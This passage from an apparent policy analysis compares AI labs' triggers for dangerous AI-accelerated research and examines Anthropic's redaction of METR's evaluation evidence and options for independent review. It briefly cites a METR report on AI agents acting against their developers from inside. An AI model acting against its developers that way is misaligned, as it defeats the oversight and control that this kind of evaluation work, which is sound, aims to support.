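Measurement error hardly matters for OpenAI's figure of 5 today, because even the top of METR's range for Anthropic is far below it. But a company that sustained a fivefold pace for four months would make 20 months of ordinary progress before the trigger applied. OpenAI therefore adds a leading indicator, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, and either condition is enough to trigger the obligations. It also has a lower "High" level, which a model reaches if it helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Google DeepMind avoids false precision by giving no number, but this lets the company decide afterwards what "substantially" meant.

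Davidson's doubling is easier to reach than Anthropic's because it counts only software progress (better algorithms, data and ways of using models) and leaves out growth in training compute. In Anthropic's illustration, doubling the pace of software progress makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast. Doubling overall progress requires software progress to be three times as fast, which is the pace Davidson considers extremely dangerous. Ignoring the different baselines, Davidson's warning would come well before Anthropic's threshold.

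Davidson proposes that companies measure software progress every two months and pause if they make three years' worth in 18 months, a period long enough that a lucky streak is less likely to trigger a pause. If AI is very likely the cause, one year's worth in six months would be enough. This shortens the delay, but evidence that AI is helping doesn't reduce the errors in the scores, and in the example above, six months of data could not distinguish an acceleration of 2 from one of 1.5. Davidson also proposes a second warning sign for sudden jumps. If a model can do enough research tasks by itself that it might soon make software progress three times as fast, the company should pause without waiting for the trend.

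The two rules also differ when the cause of a doubling is uncertain. Anthropic's policy counts a doubling only if automation is a plausible cause, while Davidson would have a company stop for at least a short time to find out the cause.

### Confidentiality and outside access

The threshold is meant to address the danger of AI progress going too fast. Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence because publishing methods that speed up progress could increase that danger. McCandlish also called the details commercially sensitive and acknowledged that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic still gave METR more access than METR had expected. Fewer companies would give evaluators access if doing so meant making their secrets public. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepts them if the assessment could not have happened otherwise.

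However, the company METR was judging decided which evidence the public could see, and it removed the kind that could have shown whether METR's conclusion was right. A company could in principle use the same power to hide an embarrassing figure, and readers could not distinguish that from a legitimate redaction. Redacting information to prevent commercial harm also does not necessarily protect the public from danger.

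Statistical agencies collect confidential data from thousands of companies, punish staff who leak it and publish only totals. When one company accounts for most of a total, they usually withhold the total too, because competitors could work out the company's figure. An agency that followed its normal rules might therefore also redact a number about Anthropic, but the agency would make that decision rather than the company, under rules that apply to everyone.

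The terms of access can improve without full publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. For the November assessment, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, so the public knows how much is missing. Redactions on this scale are also avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covers a different danger, AI agents acting against their developers from inside. METR reported that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

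Some evidence could go to people who are allowed to read it but not to publish it. A second evaluator could examine the unredacted material and state whether it supports METR's figures. Governments could also receive it. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment. Officials would need technical staff to understand it, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. But they could check the exact acceleration estimate, such as 1.97, before the company decides whether to describe it as "less than two".
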